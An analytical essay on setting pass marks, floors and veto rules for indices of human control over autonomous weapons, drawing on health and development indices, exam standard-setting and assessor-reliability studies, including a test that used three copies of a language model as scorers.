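Country indices rarely face a direct test, but the Global Health Security Index did. It appeared in October 2019, around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and scored countries on their preparedness for health emergencies. Its six categories are outbreak prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and vulnerability to biological threats.

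The Global Health Security index predicted Covid-19 outcomes poorly in early tests. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither preparedness score correlated with how quickly countries detected Covid-19 or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion for the mostly rich members of the OECD. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most of the published tests, and in several, better-prepared countries had higher mortality.

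Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the test for the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom at different dates:

| When | Correlation between index score and Covid-19 deaths per head |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | none |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |

A negative correlation means that better-prepared countries lost fewer people, as the index makers would hope. By July 2021 the score also had a correlation of −0.74 with the share of known cases that ended in death. The index looked harmful, then useless, then moderately useful within about eighteen months. The early figure may partly reflect which countries the virus reached first and how well they counted their dead. The 2020 studies alone are not enough to call the index a failure, but a correlation of −0.55 still leaves about 70% of the variation between those countries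 unexplained.

These findings don't isolate the effect of the combination rule, because a correlation between a total score and a death rate cannot show whether the index makers chose the wrong items, scored them badly or combined them badly. Requiring a minimum score in each category might have predicted deaths better or worse than adding the scores.

For weapons, the more useful lesson is to record scores before the outcome is known. The index makers published their scores before the pandemic, so they couldn't adjust them to fit what happened. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations after the damage was public, and a scorer who knows that a worm spread across the world will find it hard to give it a high mark for Predict. A fairer test would need ministries to record their scores before they deploy a weapon and investigators to compare those scores with what happened. Few ministries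 are likely to publish such records, but they could run the comparison internally.

Even then the evidence would be thin. Covid-19 reached almost every country within months, which gave researchers a large sample for one test. Wrong strikes by autonomous weapons are scattered and often disputed, and people can have too little control over a weapon for years without any strike going wrong. The early Covid studies also show why it is risky to draw conclusions from the first few incidents.

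### New formula, new prices

The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. In 2010 the UN Development Programme switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean of the three scores, to limit how far a high score on one could make up for a low score on another. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected that the new formula also implied odd tradeoffs among the three.

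Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy in the Human Development Index. For Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* gives his answer as $0.51 per person per year, less than 0.3% of the average income there. A policy that raised annual incomes by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise the country's score. The change of formula lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries. The index's implied value for extra schooling, by contrast, was many times its economic returns.

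The same absolute gain raises a geometric mean more when the starting score is low. Zimbabwe's income score was very close to 0, so a tiny absolute gain in income was a large proportional gain. This property protects the weakest component, but it also lets a small gain in that component offset large losses in the others.

The same thing would happen to weapons with one very low score. Suppose a munition scores 0.01 on Override, because its recall signal almost never works, and 0.9 on Predict. Engineers raise Override to 0.02, and this lowers Predict to 0.46. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean falls, but the geometric mean rises because 0.02 × 0.46 is slightly more than 0.01 × 0.9. It rises even though people still cannot recall the munition in practice and can now foresee its targets only about half as well.

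Francisco Rodríguez defended the index by arguing that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replies that Rodríguez also agreed that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion has the stronger argument, because it is inconsistent to reject one formula for its trade-offs and then call trade-offs irrelevant when someone examines the next one. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls the criticism compelling.

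Ravallion's remedy was a different index with less drastic trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the trade-offs in his preferred type of index are more sensible, but finds that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. An index maker has to check both the trade-offs and the rankings, because a formula can apparently do well on one and badly on the other.

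In one way this dispute is closer to human control than the medical cases are, because neither human development nor human control has a separate outcome to compare with an index. The critics still made progress by working out what the formula implied and asking whether anyone would accept it. An assessor can do the same for any index of control by calculating the exchange rates between conditions at the weapon's actual scores, especially the lowest ones.

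But Ravallion was working in familiar units. Anyone can see that 51 cents is too little for a year of life, whereas trading 0.44 on Predict for 0.01 on Override looks like ordinary arithmetic. The assessor would first have to translate the trade into concrete terms, such as knowing about half as much about what the munition will hit in return for a recall signal that works on one flight in fifty instead of one in a hundred.

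## Setting the pass marks

Putting scores into concrete terms also helps when setting a floor. NCME (2025), a teaching module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, quotes the measurement researcher Kane's distinction between a *performance standard*, the lowest adequate level of performance, and a *passing score*, which is only a point on a scale. For the loitering munition, the performance standard might be that operators can call it back whenever civilians come near the radar, and the passing score might be 0.6 on Override. Others can debate whether 0.6 is right only after the assessor has written down the standard behind it.

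The standard can come from a legal duty, an engineering requirement, or a panel's judgement of the barely acceptable case.

### Floors from the law

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, note that people had mostly used "meaningful human control" to describe a necessary threshold, without settling its details. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, proposes limiting that openness by treating distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as an "interpretative floor". Under her proposal, states may ask for control on top of these duties, but no definition of control may undermine them.

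The pass mark is too low if operators can meet it with so little control that they cannot comply with the three duties. But Crootof mainly uses the duties to argue against definitions of control that are too strict. She criticizes a 2014 list by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. The list requires a commander to be fully aware of the target area, think actively about each attack and be able to abort it quickly. Applying these conditions to every attack would make many existing weapons unlawful. Crootof also compares a precision-guided munition with a bomber flown by a pilot. The munition is often better for both sides, because it keeps troops at a distance and its accuracy reduces the need for excessive force. A rule that led commanders to use the bomber to increase human control could kill more civilians.

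This argument depends on facts about the particular weapon. Crootof writes that autonomous weapons "promise" more accuracy, but a reviewer would need test results before lowering a floor for that reason. The argument is also stronger for a weapon that reaches its target in seconds than for one that circles for an hour, because civilians can arrive during that hour.

The law is least helpful on accountability. Human Rights Watch (2016) points out that some areas of law treat control as a threshold for liability, and argues that a duty of control would close the accountability gap. Crootof disagrees, because an informed operator can launch a well-tested weapon that then commits a serious violation without anyone having acted wilfully, and international criminal law would hold nobody liable. If she is right, a floor on Audit can require that investigators can trace a strike to someone's decision,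 but not that someone could be convicted for every wrong strike, because no autonomous weapon would meet that requirement.

In November 2026 the ICRC urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). If states adopted such a ban, it would in effect set a minimum for Predict, but someone would still have to decide how much unpredictability to allow.

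### Floors from engineering

Engineers set a requirement by starting from what people have to do and working out what the weapon must allow. Suppose that in trials a crew needs 10 seconds to notice a civilian truck beside the radar, 10 to decide and 2 to send the recall signal, and the munition needs 8 to turn away. The truck must then come into the crew's view at least 30 seconds before impact.

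This kind of floor is easy to test and hard to fudge, but setting it still requires a judgement. If the crew in the trials was typical, about half of crews will be too slow, so the requirement should be based on a slower crew's time. Engineers can measure how long the slowest 5% or 1% of crews take, but they cannot say which of those percentages is acceptable.

### Floors from a panel

Examiners face the same problem when they decide how many correct answers show that someone is competent. Many use the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971 and credited to Ledyard Tucker. The American Board of Radiology, for example, uses a volunteer panel of certified radiologists to set the pass mark for its certification exams (Babcock, *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams*).

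The steps come from Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, published by the US testing organisation ETS:

1. The organisers choose qualified judges, and the judges agree on what a borderline candidate knows and can do.
2. For each question, every judge imagines 100 borderline candidates and estimates how many would answer correctly.
3. The judges show each other their estimates. If these differ by more than about 10 percentage points, a judge with a high estimate and one with a low estimate explain their reasons, and anyone may change their mind.
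4. The organisers add up each judge's estimates across the questions and average the judges' totals to get the pass mark.

To set a floor on Override, a panel could replace the questions with situations in which an attack is going wrong. Each judge estimates, for each situation, how often out of 100 the crew of a barely acceptable munition would stop the attack in time. One judge might answer 85 for a civilian truck parking beside the radar, 70 for a weather radar that the munition has mistaken for its target, and 40 when the enemy is jamming the link. That judge's floor is the average, 0.65. If five judges arrive at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the panel's floor is 0.60.

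Hardly anyone has seen a barely acceptable autonomous weapon, whereas radiologists have seen many borderline candidates. Judges' estimates of how a crew would perform with such a weapon are therefore opinions about how the crew should perform. Zieky and Perie recommend checking a panel's estimates against how real test takers performed, and trials with real crews could serve the same purpose here.

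Panels also differ from each other. Zieky and Perie state that there is no "true" pass mark for even a perfect panel to find. To study precision, *Insights into the Angoff method* (Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016) therefore built a true mark into a simulation of 4,900 panels. Panels of about 15 judges with mixed expertise usually came closest to it, and all-expert panels did worse. With ten questions or fewer, adding judges kept improving the results up to about 30. A weapons panel judging three situations should therefore be large or write more situations. The simulation assumed that judges' errors scatter around the true mark, which is doubtful if they all work for the ministry that wants the weapon.

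At the panel's mark, a borderline candidate has about an even chance of passing. Officials can then raise or lower the mark, depending on which error is worse. For airline pilots, as Zieky and Perie note, passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse. The same is usually true of weapons, though Crootof's bomber shows that wrongly rejecting a weapon can also lead to deaths.

### The total that rules out masked failures

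An assessor who prefers an index might hope to get the protection of floors by setting the total pass mark high enough. The required mark is easy to work out. Suppose a weapon scores just under the floor f on a condition with weight w, and 1 on everything else. It loses slightly more than w(1 − f) from a perfect total of 1, so its total is just under

1 − w(1 − f).

To reject every such weapon, the pass mark must be at least the largest of these values across the conditions. With a floor of 0.6 on every condition and the weights used by Nayak and colleagues, the values are:

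| Condition | Weight | 1 − w(1 − 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Predict | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0.96 |

The index can therefore rule out masked failures, as the vetoes do, only with a near-perfect pass mark of 0.96, compared with 0.875 in the 2026 index for likely civilian targets. At that mark, a weapon that scores 0.95 on all five conditions fails, although it clears every floor by 0.35. The invented defensive system, with its total of 0.91, also fails. Even if every other condition is perfect, override has to score at least about 0.87, well above the floor of 0.6 that the assessor chose.

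The least important conditions push the pass mark up, because a failure on them loses the fewest points. If the assessor added a minor sixth condition with a weight of 0.02 and the same floor, the pass mark would have to rise to 0.992. With five conditions and floors of 0.6, equal weights lower the mark only to 0.92, the lowest any weights allow, because the smallest of five weights can't exceed 0.2. Switching to the geometric mean with the original weights lowers it only to 0.95.

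### How the scale changes the result

Many conditions begin as a measurement, such as minutes, that the assessor converts into a score. The usual formula is

score = (measured value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

and the assessor picks the minimum and maximum. Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, tested how much this choice matters in two well-known country rankings, leaving the data and the official weights alone.

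The Environmental Performance Index ranks 180 countries using 40 indicators, one of which measures habitats on a scale from 0 to 1. Countries' actual values on that indicator range from 0.252 to 0.786. When Kelemen and colleagues made those two values the minimum and maximum, some countries moved up or down by as many as four places in the overall ranking. The EU's Digital Economy and Society Index scores the share of companies using AI against a maximum of 75%, although Denmark, which had the highest share, reached only 24%. Lowering the maximum to 39% moved Denmark past Finland into first place.

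The rankings changed because scoring a condition over a narrower range acts like giving it a larger weight. This happened when one assessor scored Time on a ten-minute scale and the other on a five-minute scale.

The problem is worse for a pass mark than for a ranking. A change that raises every weapon's total by 0.05 doesn't affect the ranking but may push several weapons above the pass mark. In the 2026 index, Time scores 1 when "hours or more" pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible. If "hours" means two, a weapon that allows 30 minutes scores 0.25, and if it means four, the weapon scores 0.125. With a floor of 0.2, the weapon passes on the first reading and fails on the second. Stating the floor in minutes and converting it afterwards avoids this. A floor of "at least 20 minutes" gives the same result on any scale, but a weighted total still depends on the scale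 chosen.

Grades such as low, medium and high raise a similar problem. Assessors often turn them into 0, 0.5 and 1 and take the average, which assumes that the step from low to medium is worth as much as the step from medium to high. Suppose one weapon is high on Predict and low on Override, and another is medium on both. With equal weights, both score 0.5. If medium counts as 0.7 instead, the second weapon scores higher, and if it counts as 0.3, the first does. All three values for medium are consistent with the grades, which give only an order.

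Nayak and colleagues make this assumption when they give 0.5 to an abort signal that depends on a channel that may be unavailable. An assessor who thinks such a signal is nearly useless might give it 0.2, which would lower the weapon's total by 0.09. A veto that requires "medium or better" doesn't need these numbers, because it uses only the order of the ratings.

### Sharp edges

With a floor of 0.6, a weapon that scores 0.59 fails and one that scores 0.61 passes, although the two may be practically identical. Small scoring errors then decide the verdict. If scores typically stray by 0.05 in either direction, a weapon that should score 0.61 will fall below the floor about 42% of the time, against about 2% for one that should score 0.70. Manufacturers who design to the floor make such cases common. Nayak and colleagues warn that a system built to score just above a threshold will score just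 below it when someone else assesses it.

An "undecided" band around the floor deals with this. A weapon above the band passes the condition and one below it fails. A weapon inside the band needs more trials, a second team of assessors or tighter limits on its use. Limiting the munition to a shorter flight, for instance, might lift it above the band.

The judges' disagreement can set the band's width. In a review of the Angoff method, Ricker treats the standard deviation of the judges' marks as the uncertainty in the final mark. For the five judges above that is about 0.08, so the band would run from 0.52 to 0.68. This is wider than the usual standard error of an average would make it, because that also divides by the square root of the number of judges, giving about 0.035. The wider band may still be the better choice if the next panel is likely to disagree as much as this one.

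The band also has edges, but they matter less because they separate "fail" from "test again" instead of "fail" from "pass". The larger drawback is delay. If each of five scores has a 20% chance of landing in its band, about two weapons in three will have at least one undecided condition. Armed forces in a hurry may then treat "undecided" as permission, so the rule has to define it as a refusal until someone resolves it. Meanwhile they will keep using their existing weapons, which could be less accurate.

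### Floors set to suit existing weapons

Assessors may be tempted to lower a pass mark until the weapons already in service pass, and states have an interest in this. In 2017 Article 36 reported that some states wanted to keep existing systems out of the discussion and were trying to write the claim that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist yet" into their definitions. A low pass mark has much the same effect but attracts less notice.

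Existing weapons are still relevant evidence because they show what level of control is feasible. Zieky and Perie argue that all pass marks ultimately rest on what people can do, since nobody would require students to run a mile in three minutes. But a reviewer who lowers the standard to match existing weapons may get civilians killed, which is far worse than the weak students a school gets by lowering its standard to match its students. Evidence that a level of control is feasible therefore doesn't establish that it is enough.

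The safeguard is to fix the floors before anyone scores a weapon. Zieky and Perie similarly want judges with no personal stake in being strict or lenient, and when judges rate actual people, they withhold the test scores from the judges until the rating is over. As a compromise, judges using methods like Angoff's often make their first estimates without data, then see how real candidates did and can revise. A weapons panel could do the same with results from crew trials, excluding those for the weapon awaiting approval.

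A floor fixed in advance can turn out to be badly chosen, and correcting it afterwards looks like changing the rules to get a preferred result. Corrections are reasonable if the panel gives its reasons in writing and also applies the new floor to weapons that have already been reviewed. That second condition may take a weapon out of service if the floor rises, but it removes most of the incentive to adjust a floor for one favoured system.

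### Floors for different uses

A pass mark that suits an empty desert is too low for a town. Crootof asks whether cyber operations also need their own standard, since waiting for a person to approve every action there would be dangerous.

One response is to set a floor that rises smoothly with the danger, as the 2026 index's pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. This requires a number for the danger of each mission. A simpler response is to set floors for each type of use, which a commander could apply without calculating anything. To use invented figures, a panel might not require a recall signal for the munition on a two-minute flight over open sea. It might require a signal that works on 60 attempts in 100 during an hour over desert, and on 95 in 100, with an operator watching live video, near a town.

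Setting a separate floor for each type of use takes time. In an example from Zieky and Perie, setting marks for two school subjects in six grades takes twelve two-day meetings of 13 judges each, or 312 judge-days, plus 96 days of staff time. At the same rate, setting floors for six types of use of one weapon would take six meetings. The panels also have to compare their results, because the floor near a town should never be lower than the floor over a desert. Zieky and Perie similarly warn against asking more of a proficient sixth-grader than of an advanced seventh-grader.

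Categories also make it tempting to mislabel places, such as by calling a suburb "open country". The assessor can limit this by using the strictest floor that applies to any place the weapon could reach during its flight. Some desert missions will then have to meet the town floor, unless the commander shortens the flight or draws a smaller boundary.

### When the evidence is missing

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a weapon meets a floor, because the tests never took place or the ministry keeps the results secret. An index can hide this gap if it averages only the known scores. Suppose the assessor knows the munition's other four scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9) but not its Override score. The four average 0.85. With the true Override score of 0.1 the total was 0.70, so the manufacturer would get a higher total by withholding the test results.

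Calculating the total twice, with the missing score set to 0 and then to 1, is more honest and gives the munition a range of 0.68 to 0.88. Both figures are above the pass mark of 0.60 used earlier, so the munition would pass even though nobody knows whether people can stop it. Under a veto rule, the Override condition stays open until someone produces the evidence.

In a government review, the state should bear the burden of proof because it can order tests that outsiders cannot. Additional Protocol I also obliges the state to *determine* whether the law would prohibit the weapon, and a reviewer who has no evidence on a necessary condition has not determined that. The treaty article that Nayak and colleagues propose also leaves the proof to the state, but they would require the accuser to show whose weapon it was, without relying on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test.

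This arrangement will fail some sound weapons. A small country that buys a weapon abroad may be unable to get the manufacturer's test data or afford its own trials, and would then have to reject the weapon even if it is sound. Secrecy is easier to deal with, because a ministry could submit its test results to an outside panel under seal. Nayak and colleagues suggest sealed submissions, which international criminal courts accept, to protect intelligence sources in attribution disputes.

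Researchers without such access should keep "no evidence" separate from "failed". The 2026 index gives the lower anchor when reports don't cover a condition, so an unreported log and a log that doesn't exist can both receive 0. If a ministry won't disclose any information about its abort link, a researcher can write that the ministry has not shown that the link works, but not that the link is missing.

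## Getting assessors to agree

Two assessors can apply the same floors to the same evidence and still reach different verdicts. One might read a trial report as proof that the recall signal works, while the other notices that the link was not jammed during the trial. *Inter-assessor reliability* is how consistently independent assessors reach the same finding on the same evidence. If it is low, the verdict on a weapon depends on who reviews it, and a manufacturer who dislikes one verdict has good reason to ask for another review.

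### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two assessors give the same finding. If they give the same finding on Override for 92 of 100 weapons, their percentage agreement is 92%. This figure is not adjusted for how often they would have agreed by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each assessor assigned findings at random while keeping their usual share of passes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

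Suppose the two assessors agreed on 90 passes and 2 failures among the 100 weapons, and each failed 4 that the other passed. Each assessor passed 94%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is only 0.29. If they had agreed on 46 passes and 46 failures instead, percentage agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are, so it isn't a fair way to compare agreement between two groups of weapons with different failure rates.

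The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. It divides the variation in the scores into real differences between weapons, differences between assessors (one may be stricter than another) and leftover noise. In the version that Nayak and colleagues used, it is

variation between weapons / (variation between weapons + variation between assessors + noise).

The measure of agreement between assessors depends on how much the weapons differ, so a sample with some excellent weapons and some terrible ones produces a high figure even if the assessors are too imprecise to judge a weapon near the pass mark.

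None of the three measures can detect a mistake that all the assessors share.

### How errors build up under a veto

Suppose an assessor judges each of five conditions correctly 90% of the time, and mistakes on different conditions are independent. A weapon that meets all five conditions passes only if the assessor judges every one correctly. The chance of that is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the assessor wrongly fails such a weapon 41% of the time.

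False passes are much rarer. To pass a weapon with one failing condition, the assessor has to miss the failure and judge the other four conditions correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7%. With two failing conditions, the probability is below 1%.

A reviewer who fears false passes most may accept these odds, but a longer list wrongly fails more sound weapons. With ten conditions instead of five, the assessor would wrongly fail 65% of them. This is a practical reason to keep items that fail the necessity test off a veto list. Even with five conditions, the assessor would have to be right about each one 99% of the time to bring false fails down to 5%.

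The verdict is also less reliable than the findings behind it. Two such assessors agree on any one condition 82% of the time, because both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. But they both pass a sound weapon 35% of the time and both fail it 17% of the time, so they agree on the verdict only 52% of the time, slightly more often than two coin tosses would match.

Three assessors can vote on each condition. The majority is then wrong only if at least two of them make a mistake, which happens 2.8% of the time. False fails drop to 13% and false passes to about 2.5%. The vote has to come before the veto. If each assessor applied the veto alone and the three then voted on the verdict, they would still fail 37% of sound weapons, because each assessor alone would fail 41% of them.

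These figures assume that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for a single assessor because someone strict about one condition tends to be strict about the others. In the extreme case, the assessor fails every condition in 10% of assessments, passes every condition in another 10%, and is right the rest of the time. Each condition is still judged correctly 90% of the time, but the veto now rejects 10% of sound weapons and passes 10% of bad ones. Real assessors are probably somewhere in between, so the veto may reject fewer than 41% of sound weapons and pass more than 7% of bad ones.

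The 90% is also an average, since assessors make more mistakes about weapons close to a floor.

### Averaging over conditions and averaging over people

Random errors partly cancel out in an index, and a calculation can show how much this helps compared with a veto. Suppose that each score contains a random error of typically 0.10, following a bell curve, and that the floor on each condition is 0.60. There are two invented weapons:

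- The sound weapon deserves 0.73 on every condition. With these errors, it scores below the floor on any one condition about 10% of the time, which matches the 90% used above.
- The weak-Override weapon deserves 0.73 on four conditions but only 0.47 on Override, as far below the floor as its other scores are above it.

| Rule | Sound weapon wrongly failed | Weak-Override weapon wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
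| Veto, floor 0.60, one assessor | 40% | 6% |
| Veto, floor 0.50, one assessor | 5% | 37% |
| Veto, floor 0.60, average of three assessors' scores | 6% | 1% |
| Index, pass mark 0.60, equal weights, one assessor | 0.2% | 96% |

The index almost never rejects the sound weapon. It also passes the weak-Override weapon nearly every time, because that weapon's true total is 0.68. Two assessors using the index would agree on the weak-Override weapon 92% of the time, against 88% for two using the veto. But if Override is a necessary condition, the two using the index would usually agree on the wrong verdict.

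Lowering the floor to 0.50 lets most sound weapons pass, but also more than a third of those with the weak Override. Averaging three assessors' scores for each condition before applying the floor reduces both kinds of error, and does so more than a majority vote does. Averaging works here because it combines several opinions about one condition instead of mixing different conditions.

Neither kind of averaging removes a shared error, such as one from a manufacturer's unrealistic tests. Suppose such tests raise every score by 0.10 for a weapon that deserves a total of 0.55. With a pass mark of 0.60, one assessor using the index would wrongly pass the weapon about 87% of the time. Ten assessors who read the same test report and averaged their totals would wrongly pass it almost every time, because averaging removes the random errors that would occasionally have led a single assessor to fail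 it. A second set of trials, run by someone other than the manufacturer, would help more than the nine extra assessors.

### Evidence from exams and schools

Licensing bodies face the same problem when they decide who may practise a profession. Hambleton and Slater (1997), in *Reliability of Credentialing Examinations and the Impact of Scoring Models*, reviewed how such bodies had measured reliability and added new results. They emphasise decision consistency, meaning whether a candidate who took the exam again would get the same pass or fail. They also consider it essential to estimate the error in scores near the pass mark. A reliability figure for the whole range of scores cannot replace that estimate, since most candidates score far from the pass mark. They conclude that the scoring model and the policy for setting the pass mark can substantially change how consistent and accurate the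 decisions are.

American schools provide a closer comparison, because they combine several measures to choose pupils for "gifted" programmes, which offer more advanced teaching. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014) compared how three rules affected the number of pupils chosen, how much those pupils differed in ability, and how accurate the selection was. Under "and", a pupil has to reach the mark on every measure, as under a veto. Under "or", one high score is enough. The "mean" rule averages the scores, as an index does. According to Lee (2021), a dissertation on gifted programmes in a Texas school district, they found that "and" selected the fewest pupils, "mean" selected more, and "or" selected the most.

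McBee and colleagues also simulated the system Georgia requires by law. Lee describes it as requiring high scores in three of four categories, which makes it a counting rule. In an earlier conference presentation of this work, *Combining scores in multiple criteria assessment*, Pan, Peters and McBee (2011) reported that the Georgia scheme "may perform poorly" and that alternatives did better. Counting also has a drawback for weapons. If a weapon may miss one of five conditions, and assessors judge each condition correctly 90% of the time, they wrongly fail only 8% of sound weapons but pass 69% of those with one failing condition.

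A screening step can act as an unstated "and" rule. Many schools test only pupils whom a teacher or parent has nominated, so a gifted pupil has to get through both the nomination and the test. McBee, Peters and Miller, in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification*, found that under common conditions this easily leads schools to miss more than 60% of gifted pupils. A weapons review could have the same structure if officials sent only some systems for full assessment, but there the screening would add false passes, because a weapon wrongly classed as too simple for full review would enter service without one.

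In schools, the strictness of an "and" rule depends partly on how closely the measures are correlated. If 10% of pupils reach the mark on each of two tests and the results are unrelated, only 1% reach it on both. Lee cites a correlation of 0.19 between teachers' ratings of pupils' creativity and a widely used creativity test, and warns that requiring both would identify few pupils. Both measures are supposed to capture the same quality, so a pupil who does well on one and badly on the other may just have had a bad day. Override and Audit measure different things, so a weapon that does well on one and badly on the other probably has a defect. If few weapons pass both, the low number probably reflects real defects.

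The cut-offs matter as much as the rule. According to a summary of a 2026 conference paper by the NCRGE, a research centre on gifted education at the University of Connecticut, schools can set different combination rules to select similar shares of pupils. Likewise, a veto with low enough cut-offs would pass as many weapons as a weighted score does, though not the same ones.

### Evidence from medicine

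Cochrane's RoB 2 tool largely lets the worst-rated domain set the overall rating, so its reliability is a useful guide to how consistently people would apply a veto rule when assessing human control.

In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (2020), Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues had four people independently apply the tool to one outcome from each of 70 randomly chosen trials, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two assessors.

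| What the four people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| How the trial randomised its patients | 0.45 |
| Whether researchers picked which result to report | 0.30 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.22 |
| Departures from the treatment, when studying the effect of following it | 0.21 |
| Departures from the treatment, when studying the effect of being assigned to it | 0.04 |
| Overall rating | 0.16 |

Assessors agreed less on the overall rating than on most of the individual domains. A rule that sets the overall rating by the worst domain should produce this pattern, because a disagreement about any one domain can change the overall rating. The pattern is only weak evidence for this explanation, though, because kappa also depends on how common each rating is, which varied between domains.

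The four people blamed their disagreements on new terminology, the wording of the tool's questions and their own poor knowledge of the trials' topics. Such poor knowledge would be a serious problem for a weapons panel of lawyers who know little about radio links and engineers who know little about proportionality.

Agreement between separate teams may be worse. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* tested the previous version of the tool on 109 physiotherapy trials, comparing the original review teams' ratings with those of two outsiders who had not seen them. Kappa was 0.02 for the overall rating, which is practically no agreement beyond chance. It was highest, at 0.62, for the domain that asks how researchers generated the random sequence that allocates patients to treatments. A trial report usually either describes an adequate method or doesn't. Assessors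 of human control can expect agreement to vary between questions in a similar way. Whether a log survives the attack is a fairly plain question of fact, but whether ten minutes gives people a usable chance to intervene is much more a matter of opinion.

Training helps assessors agree. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) describe how four experienced assessors rated trials for a review of cannabis treatments for multiple sclerosis. They initially rated five trials, and their kappa for the overall rating was −0.15, worse than chance. They then discussed their disagreements and wrote instructions for applying each question to this disease and treatment. With the instructions, kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the remaining eleven. Many researchers call values from 0.41 to 0.60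 "moderate" agreement. The average time per trial also fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from the eleven later trials being easier to rate. The preparation took about 40 hours, which is a lot for a review of 16 trials but very little for a weapon that took years to develop. A weapons panel could prepare in the same way by scoring a few weapons already in service, comparing notes, and writing down what counts as adequate for each condition and type of use.

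Instructions can also produce agreement without making anyone more accurate. If they tell assessors to treat any working radio link as an adequate override, four assessors will give the same score to a link that an enemy can easily jam. Assessors should therefore write instructions that describe what operators must be able to do, and check those instructions against crew trials. Some disagreements, such as whether a machine may choose who dies, should remain after discussion because no instruction about reading the evidence can settle them.

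### Three copies of one model

Nayak and colleagues checked the reliability of their index of human control with three instances of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, instead of people. They gave each instance the scoring anchors and one-line summaries of the twelve cases, but no access to the paper, its scores or the other instances.

The three assessors agreed closely. The intraclass correlation was 0.97 overall and ranged across the five conditions from 0.84 for Time to 0.99. But all three scored the invented defensive system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark of 0.875. It was the only system that had passed when Nayak and colleagues scored it, at 0.91.

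These results are consistent because the 0.97 measures only how closely the three instances agreed with each other, not with Nayak and colleagues. On the defensive system, the instances' scores differed by only 0.02 but were about 0.10 below Nayak and colleagues' score, and the pass mark lay in between.

The mixture of cases also inflates the 0.97. Suppose eleven weapons all have a true score of 0.20 and a twelfth has 0.81, and that assessors make random errors of typically 0.05. The intraclass correlation would be about 0.93, even though any ranking of the eleven would reflect only random error. Nayak and colleagues' sample has a similar shape, with eleven incidents that score low and one invented system that scores high. They give no figure for the incidents alone.

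The other measures of agreement give very different results for the verdicts. Nayak and colleagues passed one case out of twelve and the model instances passed none, so they agreed on 11 of the 12 verdicts, or 92%. But any assessor who fails every case will agree with Nayak and colleagues on 11 of the 12, so kappa is 0. That kappa is fragile because it depends on one case, and for the same reason the 92% is no more informative.

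Nayak and colleagues conclude that the anchors seem to "determine scores rather than leave them to the scorer", but their own comparison counts against this. Instances of the model used the same anchors as they did, yet scored every real incident lower, by 0.20 on average. That is a large gap, since Nayak and colleagues' own totals for the incidents average only 0.29. They gave Volt Typhoon 0.66, their highest total for any incident, while the instances gave no incident more than 0.37.

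Part of the gap may come from the evidence, because a one-line summary leaves out nearly everything and the instances may have been stricter than Nayak and colleagues about choosing the lower anchor when evidence is missing. If so, the totals depend on the length of the case file, which is also a problem for an index that outsiders are supposed to apply to secret weapons.

Three instances of one model are not independent assessors, because they have the same training and internal settings. If the model tends to read "a channel that may be unavailable" harshly, all three will. Keeping them apart prevents them from copying each other's answers but doesn't remove this shared tendency. It is like asking one person the same question on three days when they have forgotten their earlier answers. This can expose a very vague anchor, which might produce scattered scores even from one person, but it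 doesn't test whether other people would read the anchor the same way.

Statisticians can express the overlap as an effective number of assessors. If the errors of n assessors have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With three assessors and a correlation of 0.9, the result is 3 / 2.8, or about 1.07. Nobody has measured the correlation between the three instances' errors, because that would require knowing the correct scores, but it is probably high. Models from different developers would be better, although they learn from much of the same text. Human assessors' errors can also be correlated, for example if they all trained at the same staff college.

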